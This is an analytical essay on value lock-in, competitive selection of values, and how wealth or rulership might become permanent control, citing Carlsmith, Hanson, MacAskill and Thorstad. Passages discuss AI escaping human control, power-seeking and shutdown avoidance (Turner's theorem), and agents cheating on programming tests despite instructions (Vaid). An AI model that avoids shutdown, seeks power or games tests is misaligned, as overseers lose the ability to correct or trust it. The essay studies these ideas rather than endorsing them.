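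The usual reply is that a far-sighted agent can copy whatever works. Someone who wants leisure can work as hard as the family that loves work, for a century if necessary, and rest afterwards. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* traces this argument to Carl Shulman in 2012. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later called a version of it the "strategy-stealing assumption". In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith illustrates it with a utilitarian who competes with a machine that wants to make paperclips. The two behave identically until the end, when the machine turns its resources into paperclips and the utilitarian turns his into happiness. If this is right, competition rewards patience and skill but has no effect on final goals.

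The plan works only if the agent that eventually collects the wealth still wants what the first agent wanted. A far-sighted agent therefore has to make sure its later self and its successors share its values. An agent that accepts successors with any values, as long as they are powerful, can skip this work. Carlsmith lists this advantage among several ways strategy-stealing might fail.

Guarding its values can slow an agent's growth. The agent may delay adopting a new kind of mind while it tests whether that mind shares its goals. It may also make fewer copies of itself if it can't be certain they will stay loyal, just as a country that required such certainty of its colonies would found very few. It may even avoid experiences that could change it.

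The plan also works only if the agent can at some point safely stop growing. If it starts to spend its wealth while rivals are still growing, it falls behind, so it has to keep postponing the spending. If stopping never becomes safe, the agent behaves the same way as one that wants growth for its own sake.

### What guarding costs

Suppose that guarding its values lowers an agent's annual growth rate by 0.5 percentage points. Compared with a rival that starts at the same size and doesn't guard its values, the agent will be 39 per cent smaller after a century. It will be about one-twelfth of the rival's size after 500 years and less than a thousandth after 1,400 years.

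Guarding its values holds the agent back much less if the cost does not rise with the agent's size. Suppose the agent's wealth would otherwise grow by 3 per cent a year, and guarding costs a fixed sum each year equal to 0.5 per cent of its starting wealth. The agent then never falls more than about 17 per cent behind its rival, because the fixed sum becomes tiny compared with its wealth. Storing exact copies of a founder's mind probably costs about the same for a large institution as for a small one. Supervising workers costs more as their number grows, so the total probably includes both fixed and rising costs.

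A rival that doesn't guard its values risks losing them. If its goals have a 0.5 per cent chance of changing each year, they have only an 8 per cent chance of lasting 500 years. The guarded agent in the first example certainly keeps its goals but ends up with about 8 per cent of its rival's wealth. If results are proportional to wealth, the two approaches serve the original goals equally well on average. An agent should therefore guard its values whenever doing so slows its yearly growth by less than it reduces the yearly risk of drift.

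That is a good reason to guard one's values, but guarding them is a poor way to gain outsized power. An agent with a twelfth of its rival's wealth will not dominate that rival, even if guarding its values was right by its own standards.

### Selection for growth

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models what would happen if competition lasted long enough to select the competitors' values. Its competitors are colonists spreading from star to star, though Hanson suggests that companies exploring possible designs may behave similarly.

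Each colony builds up resources and then launches "seeds" towards other stars, and whoever lands on an empty star first keeps it. The model assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony can act on its own, and that nobody enforces property rights over empty stars.

Suppose that, on average, more than one seed from each colony at the front survives to found another colony. Some colonies could then accept fewer surviving seeds in exchange for slightly more speed, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until exactly one seed per colony survives on average and the colonists have nothing left to trade for speed. At that point, a colony that launches 1,000 seeds loses about 999 of them.

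A race to colonize space favors colonists who value speed above everything else, even if none of the first colonists do. Those who stop to enjoy a star fall behind, so eventually only those who do whatever speed requires remain at the front. Carlsmith calls agents that want only to grow and consume resources "locusts", a name he later regretted. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster to the next.

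Growth-seeking values have a further advantage, because selection preserves them without any effort. If some of a growth-seeking agent's descendants lose interest in growth, they fall behind and the others take their place. An agent with any other goal has to spend resources to keep its descendants committed to that goal.

Carlsmith distinguishes competition with locusts from an ordinary wasteful race. In an ordinary race, both agents want to use the galaxy later and would prefer to burn less of it, so both gain by agreeing to slow down. A locust has no reason to agree, because it wants to burn the galaxy.

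The effect of selection depends on the number of generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's colonists go through many generations because they travel short distances. The long-range settlement that *Space races* considers involves only a few. If a growth-loving type gains 1 per cent on the others in each generation, it gains about 10 per cent in ten generations but a factor of about 10^43 in 10,000. Selection therefore has fewer chances to change an agent that lives for a very long time and rarely replaces itself, though its rivals may be changing quickly.

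Selection also needs variation. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) models populations of AI systems that are more likely to reproduce if they appear well aligned. Chance and the starting mix of beliefs largely determined the outcome when there was no mutation. Adding mutation made the effect of selection clearer, and stronger selection for apparent alignment then slightly reduced the systems' true value. Exact copying could therefore limit how far competition changes a population's values, but a single lineage that copies itself inexactly could reintroduce variation.

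One set of values won't necessarily win everywhere, even with plenty of variation and time. Carlsmith admits that picking a locust as the rival from among all possible agents is slightly unfair, because real competition may never produce one. He also doubts that competitiveness can be measured on a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

### A coalition large enough to stop the race

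A coalition that already controls nearly everything has much less to fear from selection. If it has 99 per cent of all resources and a growth-seeking rival has the rest, the coalition could divide itself into 99 parts, each as large as the rival, and have each part grow by copying the rival's methods. Even if guarding its values slowed the coalition's annual growth by 0.5 percentage points, the rival would need about 920 years to catch up. The coalition could use that time to stop the rival from growing.

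The coalition would have to act early. In a 1998 email to Wei Dai, Hanson wrote that if some colonists get ahead of the rest, the resources needed to catch them grow roughly exponentially with their lead. If the amount doubled with each year of lead, for example, it would be about 1,000 times higher after ten years. Dai agreed that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area, so the coalition would need reliable members everywhere along the colonization front. Hanson (2008) likewise argues that the kinds of colonist that prevail depend on how strongly people coordinate during a crucial era.

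Carlsmith thinks that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over locust-like competition, but he finds this control frightening. He compares it to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. A coalition with enough power to ban certain values could become a tyranny, or could stop people from learning and experimenting. Competition could also continue inside the coalition. If officials who want power for its own sake win more promotions, the coalition may end up with the values it was set up to suppress.

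### When competition shapes the future

Assadi asks whether humanity as a whole will choose its future. In what he calls an "evolutionary future", competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but farming produced more food from the same land and so supported larger populations. When the two groups fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Nobody could have prevented this, because Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across the world.

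Competition could produce an evolutionary future in two ways. If technology eventually stops advancing, the practices that work best at that level could remain dominant indefinitely. Or competition could change what people want, in which case anyone who later stopped it would already have different values. Assadi considers three conditions that might prevent both:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants.
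- Independent states or groups could agree to avoid such practices and enforce the agreement themselves.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors, as hunter-gatherers on remote islands once could.

The second condition already exists on a small scale. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting spots, moved along by one each day, and enforced the system themselves.

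If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, its probability has a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

The second and third probabilities assume that the earlier conditions are absent. Someone who gives each condition an even chance must put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5 per cent or more. To get this bound below 1 per cent, they would have to give each condition a chance of about 78 per cent. These figures assume that people do not first go extinct or lose control to AI. If there is a 20 per cent chance of that, the 12.5 per cent bound falls to 10 per cent.

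The assumption of inevitability is open to doubt, because practices that put a society at a disadvantage can last a long time. Assadi gives the example that many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He gives two reasons why such choices may become harder to sustain. People now live far above subsistence, but this may not last if economic growth stops while populations keep rising. Technology also changes so quickly that selection has little time to favour the practices best suited to any one stage, but it would have more time if progress slowed.

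The bound could also be too low, since a world government might fail to use its power or might not last. A government that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have held power for only a small part of the time Earth can support life.

Assadi mentions that an end to ageing could help humanity choose its future, because leaders could stay in office. But an ageless ruler with powerful neighbours may still have to adopt their methods or lose to them.

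### Several undying agents with opposed goals

Long life does not end competition. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson observes that until recently people thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria clearly compete. A reader of Forethought's newsletter similarly asked whether several AI institutions with conflicting values might fight until one had wiped out the rest, or keep evolving as life on Earth has.

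A stalemate between such agents is unlikely to last forever, for the same reason that any institution with a constant risk of failing eventually fails. If one of them has a 1 per cent chance each century of finding a way to defeat the other, the chance that this happens within 10,000 years is 63 per cent.

Peaceful growth can also upset the balance. If one agent grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster than the other, its relative size multiplies by about 2.7 every thousand years. The slower agent may foresee this and fight while it still has a chance of winning.

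Assadi uses the work of the political scientist James Fearon to explain that both sides usually have something to gain from a bargain. Suppose two agents dispute resources worth 100 units, the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20 units. On average, the first would get 48 units from fighting and the second 32. Any peaceful division that gives the first between 48 and 68 units is better for both. But the first agent may become stronger with the resources it gains, and could then demand the rest. If the second expects this and cannot prevent it, it may prefer to fight immediately.

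Patience can make this problem better or worse. Suppose an agent could gain 20 units by breaking a treaty but would then lose 1 unit a year in trade for ever. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the lost trade is worth 10 units today, so the agent breaks the treaty. At 1 per cent, the lost trade is worth 100 units, so the agent keeps the treaty. But at 1 per cent the agent would also fight a war that uses up 20 units now and brings in 1 unit a year for ever, which it would not fight at 10 per cent.

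Assadi describes some ways to make promises more reliable. Each side could leave a large deposit with a third party that it would lose by breaking the agreement, or the two could build machines together to enforce it. But they would have to trust the machines. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote nuclear weapons inspection software that appeared to work properly but was designed to give false results. The winning program could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

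The agents could also merge by creating a single successor that pursues a mixture of their goals, weighted by each agent's strength. Neither would then remain separate and able to break the agreement. Assadi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that sufficiently intelligent agents can probably act as one, but is not fully convinced. Advanced AI systems may understand their own workings little better than people understand their brains, which would make it hard for them to prove their intentions.

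An agent with stable final goals could merge with a rival if it expected to achieve more of what it wanted that way than by fighting, unless it refused to create any successor with different goals. The merged agent might gain decisive power, but its values would not exactly match those of either original agent.

### When fixed values are a handicap or an advantage

Experiments on bacteria show how inflexibility can be a disadvantage. *Second-order selection against the immortal* describes two competing strains in biologist Richard Lenski's laboratory. One did better at first, but the other was more likely to acquire further useful mutations and eventually overtook it. When the researchers replayed the competition many times, the more adaptable strain usually won. Adaptability matters most to organisms that are poorly suited to their surroundings, so a rigid agent would probably be at the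 greatest disadvantage after a large change in the world.

The losing strain was less able to improve, a handicap closer to having fixed methods than fixed goals. An agent that kept its final goals but changed everything else could avoid much of this handicap. That would be harder for a mind whose goals and methods are as closely linked as a person's.

A goal doesn't put an agent at a disadvantage when acting on it is also the best way to grow. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) measures how much a group of AI copies loses by departing from the behaviour that maximises its long-run growth. It leaves out situations where the same action best serves both of the agent's objectives, because there is no conflict to resolve. For instance, an honest trader gives up very little by being honest in a market where cheats soon lose their customers.

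Fixed values can even help an agent grow if others know about them. Suppose a borrower has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of changing its goals and refusing to repay. Lenders would charge about 0.5 percentage points of extra interest to cover the risk. An agent that could prove its goals were fixed would avoid this charge, provided those goals gave it reason to repay. If it borrowed as much as it owned, it would save 0.5 per cent of its own wealth a year, enough to cover the guarding cost in the first example.

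| Condition | Effect of fixed goals on an agent's share |
|---|---|
| New territory or new kinds of mind keep appearing, and checking successors takes time | Handicap |
| Guarding costs rise in proportion to wealth | Handicap that compounds |
| Guarding costs are fixed or paid only once | Small handicap |
| All rivals pay the same guarding costs | Neutral |
| The agent's goals and growth call for the same actions | Neutral, apart from guarding costs |
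| Others can verify the goals, and the goals favour keeping promises | Possible advantage |

The handicap is probably greatest while resources remain unclaimed, because speed matters most then. Being trustworthy may matter more once every resource has an owner and agents can gain mainly by trading. But by then, faster and less careful rivals may already own most of the resources.

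## From a large share of wealth to decisive control

An agent that owns most of the world's resources still depends on others to recognize its ownership. A land deed or a share certificate matters because courts, police, banks and registrars act on it. England's monasteries held perhaps a fifth of the country's land in 1535, and the Crown had taken all of it by the end of 1540. Premise 6, that a large enough share of wealth becomes decisive power, therefore needs an account of how an owner could control these institutions or do without them.

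Money can buy lobbyists, newspapers and guards. An owner can also threaten to invest elsewhere, and Trammell and Patel explain why full automation would strengthen that threat. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor then reinvests all returns in the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade, but if capital earns 100 per cent, this takes less than a year. Robot factories also would not need a skilled workforce, so they could operate almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or in space.

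Owners of capital have some power over each government because they can threaten to move their capital elsewhere. The threat works only while they have somewhere else to move it, and they still need at least one government to protect it. Trammell and Patel suggest that the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow all the others combined and become too strong for them to sanction. Its government would then hold the power, and could tax or seize the capital.

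### Property law after full automation

In 2026 the technology writer Ben Thompson argued, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, that Trammell and Patel's imagined future is inconsistent because AI becomes good enough to do everything, yet people still control it and property law still works as it did in 2025. Thompson finds it more realistic that such capable AI would escape human control. If people did start moving towards this kind of abundance, he expects their ideas about property would change considerably.

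An owner could therefore lose everything because the machines stopped obeying, or because other people stopped accepting that a few owners should have so much. But other people's objections matter only if those people can act on them. Machines that obey their owner can also guard its property, and an owner with enough of them would not need a court to recognise its title. Thompson is probably right that property law would not survive unchanged, but it could change in the owner's favour. The outcome would depend on who commanded the armed machines, which might be a government or the company that wrote their software rather than the largest shareholder.

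Thompson also asks whether it would matter who owned the robots if everybody had every material thing they wanted. Such people might have little reason to seize a vast fortune, but they would have equally little reason to defend it against someone who tried.

Trammell and Patel describe a theory, associated with the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, that democracy spread because industry gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. On this view, people would lose their political power soon after machines replaced them in production, because their strikes would no longer harm the owners. A ruling elite with a robotic army could also put down a revolt without popular support.

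Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive this. In their view, people can gain power by being able to destroy things as well as by being needed to produce them, and AI may help more people do great damage, for example with biological weapons. They imagine a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay $100,000 a year. They hope a society could deliberately give everyone enough of this general kind of power to demand a say, but not enough to bring down the world. They compare this to going to the gym, which people started doing once their jobs no longer kept them fit.

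Preserving democracy by leaving many people able to cause a catastrophe seems dangerous. If a million people could each cause one, and each had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of doing so, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 10 per cent a year. An ageless owner would face that risk for as long as others had this power, so it would have a strong reason to disarm them.

Trammell and Patel's other proposals depend on governments acting while voters still have power. They expect redistribution to get easier for as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need high incomes to encourage hard work, and because people see inequality from inherited capital as less fair than inequality from wages. Besides a tax on capital, they suggest requiring rich individuals to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. That would directly stop the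 most patient savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's.

### Would the agent want control?

An owner that wants only to keep and increase its fortune might not want to govern anyone. The usual reason to expect otherwise is the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The standard examples are resources, survival and power.

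*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis do not establish a version strong enough to support warnings about AI. Those warnings depend on the claim that many agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. That is much harder to show than that power would be useful to many agents. Thorstad, for example, has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

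One defence is that developers will deploy AI systems whose goals differ from what people want. Thorstad replies that a small difference would not make a system dangerous. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals, but it would not be a threat. A dangerous system would need to have very little objection to disempowering people, or want something else enough to outweigh that objection.

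The known failures are much smaller. For example, researchers rewarded one system for the height of a red toy brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one, but it turned the brick on its side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a far worse case, in which a superintelligent system, told to cure cancer quickly, gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs. When Thorstad put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, it refused and explained why the plan was wrong.

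GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence about what an AI agent would do, because a system can identify an action as wrong and still take it. In Vaid's experiments, agents clearly told not to cheat usually did so after seeing the system accept a teammate's cheat. Cheating on a programming test is very different from disempowering humanity, but moral understanding is evidently a less reliable safeguard than Thorstad suggests.

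The AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a more formal defence in 2021. Suppose, for example, that an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places where it can stay. If three different rewards are assigned at random to these three outcomes, the highest is in the room two times out of three, so a patient agent will usually prefer to stay switched on. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, across all possible rearrangements of the rewards, the larger set of options is the better choice at least as often as the smaller one. They conjectured that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

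Thorstad replies that the theorem supports the claim that agents will avoid shutdown, but that an agent can want to stay switched on without wanting to rule anyone. Thorstad also argues that the theorem's result depends on how the options are counted. Suppose the agent's designers replace shutdown with a network of 98 harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move among but never leave. The highest reward is then in the network 98 times out of 100, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to enter it. If a sensible agent would value all these states about equally, the number of states doesn't reliably predict what it will do, which undermines the original argument as well.

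Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents from random rewards. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the two values were swapped. But a normal upbringing would be very unlikely to produce the swapped values, so it isn't just luck that this person helps her. An AI system that learns from good, if imperfect, training might likewise be very unlikely to end up with most of the possible values.

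These objections matter less for an owner that has already accumulated wealth for centuries. Its goals are not a random sample of possible goals, since it has lasted and kept saving partly because it always wants more. Thorstad's point about the bank still applies, however. For example, a church that wants to convert everyone might refuse to do so by force.

A long-lived owner also has a defensive reason to seek control, even if it has no desire to rule. Suppose it has a 0.5 per cent risk each year of losing everything to a government. It could try to take over the government, with a 20 per cent chance of losing everything in the attempt, and success would cut the yearly risk to 0.05 per cent. The attempt lowers its chance of surviving the next 20 years from 90 to 79 per cent, but raises its chance of surviving the next century from 61 to 76 per cent. The takeover improves the odds only over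 periods longer than about 50 years, so a patient owner has a reason to attempt it that a short-sighted one lacks, unless it has moral objections.

### Rulers who do not age

A ruler already has the control that a rich owner would have to acquire. In *What the Future Holds*, a Bet On It post summarizing his chapter on totalitarianism, Bryan Caplan points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China began moving towards a market economy after Mao died. He concludes that the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession. Ending ageing would remove the most predictable reason that rulers are replaced.

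Anders Sandberg's estimate that this would add only four years to the average dictator's rule seems to conflict with Caplan's warning. Sandberg explained his method to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, where he called it "a little statistical model". He took databases of political leaders and fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method in medical statistics. In its simplest form, the risk that a leader of age a loses power after t years in office is

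h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b × a)

Here h₀(t) is the part of the risk that depends on time in office, and b measures the effect of age. If each extra year of age raised the risk by 3 per cent, age alone would make the risk for a ruler who took power at 45 about 2.4 times as high by 75. Keeping the ruler's age, a, fixed shows what would happen if the ruler did not age.

The average dictator in the data ruled for about 12 years, so the extra four would lengthen that by a third. The risk was high at first, fell as rulers got rid of their competitors, and then slowly rose, partly because of ageing. Sandberg said that relatively few dictators die at home in bed and that most are brought down by the people around them.

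Sandberg and Caplan disagree about Stalin, who had a research programme to make himself immortal. Caplan thinks that if it had worked, Stalin would have had an 80 per cent chance of still being in power in 2018, 65 years after his actual death. This implies a yearly risk of losing power of about 0.3 per cent. A ruler with a constant risk and an average reign of 16 years would have a yearly risk of 6.25 per cent, and a less than 2 per cent chance of lasting those 65 years. But by 1953 Stalin had killed or removed nearly all his serious rivals, which Sandberg's data suggest lowers the risk.

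The average length of rule is also a poor guide to the few rulers who matter most. It would rise by four years if every dictator ruled for four more years, or if two out of 100 ruled for 200 more years and the rest gained nothing. We cannot easily use past data to distinguish these cases, because no ruler in the data was ageless.

Some rulers would last a long time even if none were unusually secure. Kendall-Taylor, in *When Dictators Die*, counted 55 dictators in 2016. If the world always had that many, and each faced a 6.25 per cent risk of losing power every year, a dictator who went on to rule for a century would take power about once every 185 years. Any given ruler's chance of lasting a millennium would still be practically zero.

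Sandberg's estimate may also be too low for today's dictators, because more of them are now at an age when natural death is a serious risk. Nyrup finds that dictators' average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while democratic leaders still average about 55. Better medicine might explain the rise, but dictators may also have become harder to remove or started taking power later in life.

The death of a dictator rarely ends the regime. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports that Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place the following year in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent when the ruler left in other ways, such as a coup or civil war. Part of the difference must come from selection, since a ruler who dies in office probably had a secure regime.

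This is consistent with Caplan, because a regime can survive while its aims change. The Soviet and Chinese communist parties both stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died, so both deaths count among the 87 per cent. Yet both countries changed greatly afterwards. Ending ageing might therefore do little to make dictatorships last longer, but it could remove the main occasion on which long-lasting ones soften their policies.

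### A hegemon that suppresses its rivals

Power in one country is not decisive, because other countries can resist. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, lists reasons why past rulers could not keep their societies from changing. The rulers died, new generations replaced their supporters, they could not monitor everything, and natural events disrupted their plans. Karnofsky thinks advanced technology could greatly reduce all of these obstacles, but he is less sure it could do the same for attacks by other societies.

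In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how such attacks might end. He expects that if AI speeds up its own development, a small lead could soon become decisive, leaving one country or alliance far stronger than all others. That country or alliance could then write a constitution and have AI systems enforce it. All military and police machines would obey the constitution, refer disputes to a central AI, and watch for anyone trying to build armed machines that wouldn't obey it, so no rival could grow strong enough to resist.

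Caplan describes a dilemma for a totalitarian state with free neighbours. If it exposes its future leaders to foreign ideas, their faith in the regime may weaken, but if it doesn't, it will fall dangerously behind. A totalitarian state without rivals could keep everyone isolated, because stagnation would not put it at risk.

Suppressing every rival would require extremely good surveillance. Suppose people make ten secret attempts a year to build a rival force, and the hegemon detects 99.9 per cent of them. The chance that at least one goes undetected within a century is about 63 per cent. The hegemon would have to keep improving its surveillance or make people less willing to rebel, for example by designing citizens who approve of it.

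A hegemon might also choose not to keep its power, though MacAskill thinks a dictator may well want to keep it indefinitely. He accepts that a dictator could hand power back or spend a long time reflecting on what to do with it, but he thinks long reflection is less likely because a dictator need never listen to anyone who disagrees. He also expects particularly bad results, since the people likely to become global dictators are more likely than other people to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic.

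### When defence is easier than attack

Power could also become fixed without a hegemon. MacAskill's second mechanism is defence-dominance, where territory is much easier to defend than to conquer. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. If technology stopped advancing while defenders had the advantage, the existing division of territory might last indefinitely.

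Decisive power is harder to get when defenders have an advantage over attackers. Suppose wealth converts freely into arms and an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. An owner then needs 75 per cent of all wealth to defeat everyone else combined, instead of just over half. If its wealth grew one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, going from half to three quarters would take about 110 years. If the attacker needs ten times the defender's strength, the required share is 91 per cent. But at that ratio, an owner with only a tenth of all wealth could also hold out against the rest of the world.

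MacAskill thinks defence-dominance could become permanent once people settle space. Whoever first claimed a star system could keep it for ever, so the first division of territory would matter greatly. Among the rules he considers, finders keepers would give most of the territory to the groups with the most power at the time, while government auctions could let the richest buyers turn their wealth directly into lasting control. The territory might be claimed soon after the technology became available, since sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output.

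An auction of star systems would not reward patience the way the argument expects. A saver with a millionth of the world's wealth could buy about a millionth of the systems, or 100,000 if the galaxy has 100 billion. That would be an immense fortune by today's standards, but the saver's share would be no larger than before. If nobody could take territory by force or wanted to sell, that share might never grow, and an owner that needed another 1,400 years to catch up would have started too late.

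### Escape velocity in numbers

MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" allows a ruler to start with a much weaker grip, since 10 secure years can buy another 20, and then another 40. Whether this leads to permanent rule depends on how quickly the risk falls. If the risk of losing power in year n is hₙ, the chance of surviving the first n years is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

If every yearly risk is below 100 per cent, this product has a limit above zero only if the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite. A risk that falls every year may still fall too slowly for the sum to be finite. In the following examples, the first-year risk is 1 per cent.

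| Risk in year n | Risk in year 1,000 | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts a million years | Lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 | 0 |
| 1/(n + 99) | 0.09% | 50% | 9% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 1/(n + 9)² | 0.0001% | 91% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the second row, the yearly risk falls by more than 90 per cent over 1,000 years, but the yearly risks still add up to infinity, so the regime is certain to end eventually. In the third row, the yearly risks add up to about 0.1. Most of that risk comes in the first few decades, and a regime that survives them will probably never fall.

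In the earlier example, where each of MacAskill's stages succeeds with a probability of 95 per cent, the yearly risk roughly halves whenever the regime's age doubles, as in the second row. Such a regime cannot last for ever, but because so few stages cover so many years, it has about a 43 per cent chance of surviving a million years and about a 26 per cent chance of surviving a billion. If the risk per stage also halved each time, from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, its chance of lasting for ever would be about 90 per cent.

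The yearly risks therefore need to have a finite sum only if the rule is to be permanent. For any shorter period, the ruler's ability to keep halving the yearly risk matters more. A small risk that the ruler cannot reduce, such as a natural disaster, would eventually outweigh the risks that the ruler can.

The historical evidence for such a steep fall is poor. *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that the American founders may have achieved escape velocity for some of their values, which have lasted more than 250 years in recognisable form. But the oldest premodern states faced a high and roughly constant risk, and Sandberg found that the risk to dictators rises again late in their rule. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020) models emperors' reigns with a power law, under which the risk falls as a reign gets longer, though it starts to fall again after a change point. A pure power law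 has the same weakness as the second row of the table, because its risks have no finite sum. Some of the apparent fall may also have occurred because weak emperors were removed early, rather than because individual emperors became more secure.

Karnofsky argues that lock-in might happen anyway if it becomes possible, because a society that declines to fix its institutions will keep getting chances to change its mind, but may never get another choice once it accepts. Suppose a new government takes office every five years, and each has a 1 per cent chance of choosing lock-in. The chance that at least one will choose it within 1,000 years is 87 per cent. Karnofsky says he is far from confident in his reasoning about lock-in, and this argument assumes that the first attempt would succeed.

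### Hanson's objections

Hanson doubts that anyone would get the chance to take control. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he complains that MacAskill's 2022 book offers only one scenario that seems even remotely able to produce a takeover. In this scenario, often called "foom", a single AI quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity combined. MacAskill claimed that slower scenarios could also lead to a takeover, but Hanson says MacAskill did not try to show how.

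*Persistent Path-Dependence* partly answers this objection. Its likely winner is a country or alliance that already has an army, a territory and a large economy, so no single AI has to outgrow the world from nothing. The argument still depends on a sudden leap, because rivals that had several decades could copy the leader's technology or unite against it. If AI speeds up progress for every major power at about the same rate, Hanson's objection still applies. Accumulating wealth slowly doesn't require a leap, but it gives governments centuries to notice and intervene.

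Hanson also worries that attempts to prevent lock-in could cause it. In his book, MacAskill suggested international norms or laws to stop any one country becoming too populous, and a long period of reflection before people made irreversible choices. He recognised a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in of values. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimated the danger, because any body strong enough to limit competition among countries would also be strong enough to impose its own values. Competition might make values converge eventually, but Hanson guesses that they would converge much faster under central regulators.

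In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan warned that turning to world government to deal with global risks could prepare the way for totalitarianism. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also warns that totalitarians could capture institutions set up to control dangerous technologies, though it considers such outcomes not particularly likely, because a regime would face serious technical problems and widespread resistance.

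Whether a world regulator reduces the overall danger depends on how long it has to last. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that some country will take over the world during a dangerous period of 50 years, and that a regulator would prevent this. If the regulator has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of being taken over by a would-be dictator, it adds a risk of only about 5 per cent over the 50 years. Over 500 years, the added risk is about 39 per cent, and the world would have been safer without the regulator. A regulator that reliably closed after 50 years would avoid most of this risk, but its officials could easily extend their terms.

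Without a regulator, though, competition might select values that almost nobody wants. Karnofsky suggests that keeping values free to change might require deliberate measures to prevent both lock-in and unlimited competition. Hanson's worry would also apply to whoever enforced those measures.

Finally, Hanson argues that nobody could hold power for ever, because any civilisation from Earth would meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. That estimate is very uncertain, and if star systems are easy to defend, the aliens might not be able to capture those already settled from Earth. Even if Hanson is right, a billion years is about 700,000 times as long as the 1,400 years in which a patient owner might come to hold half of all wealth.
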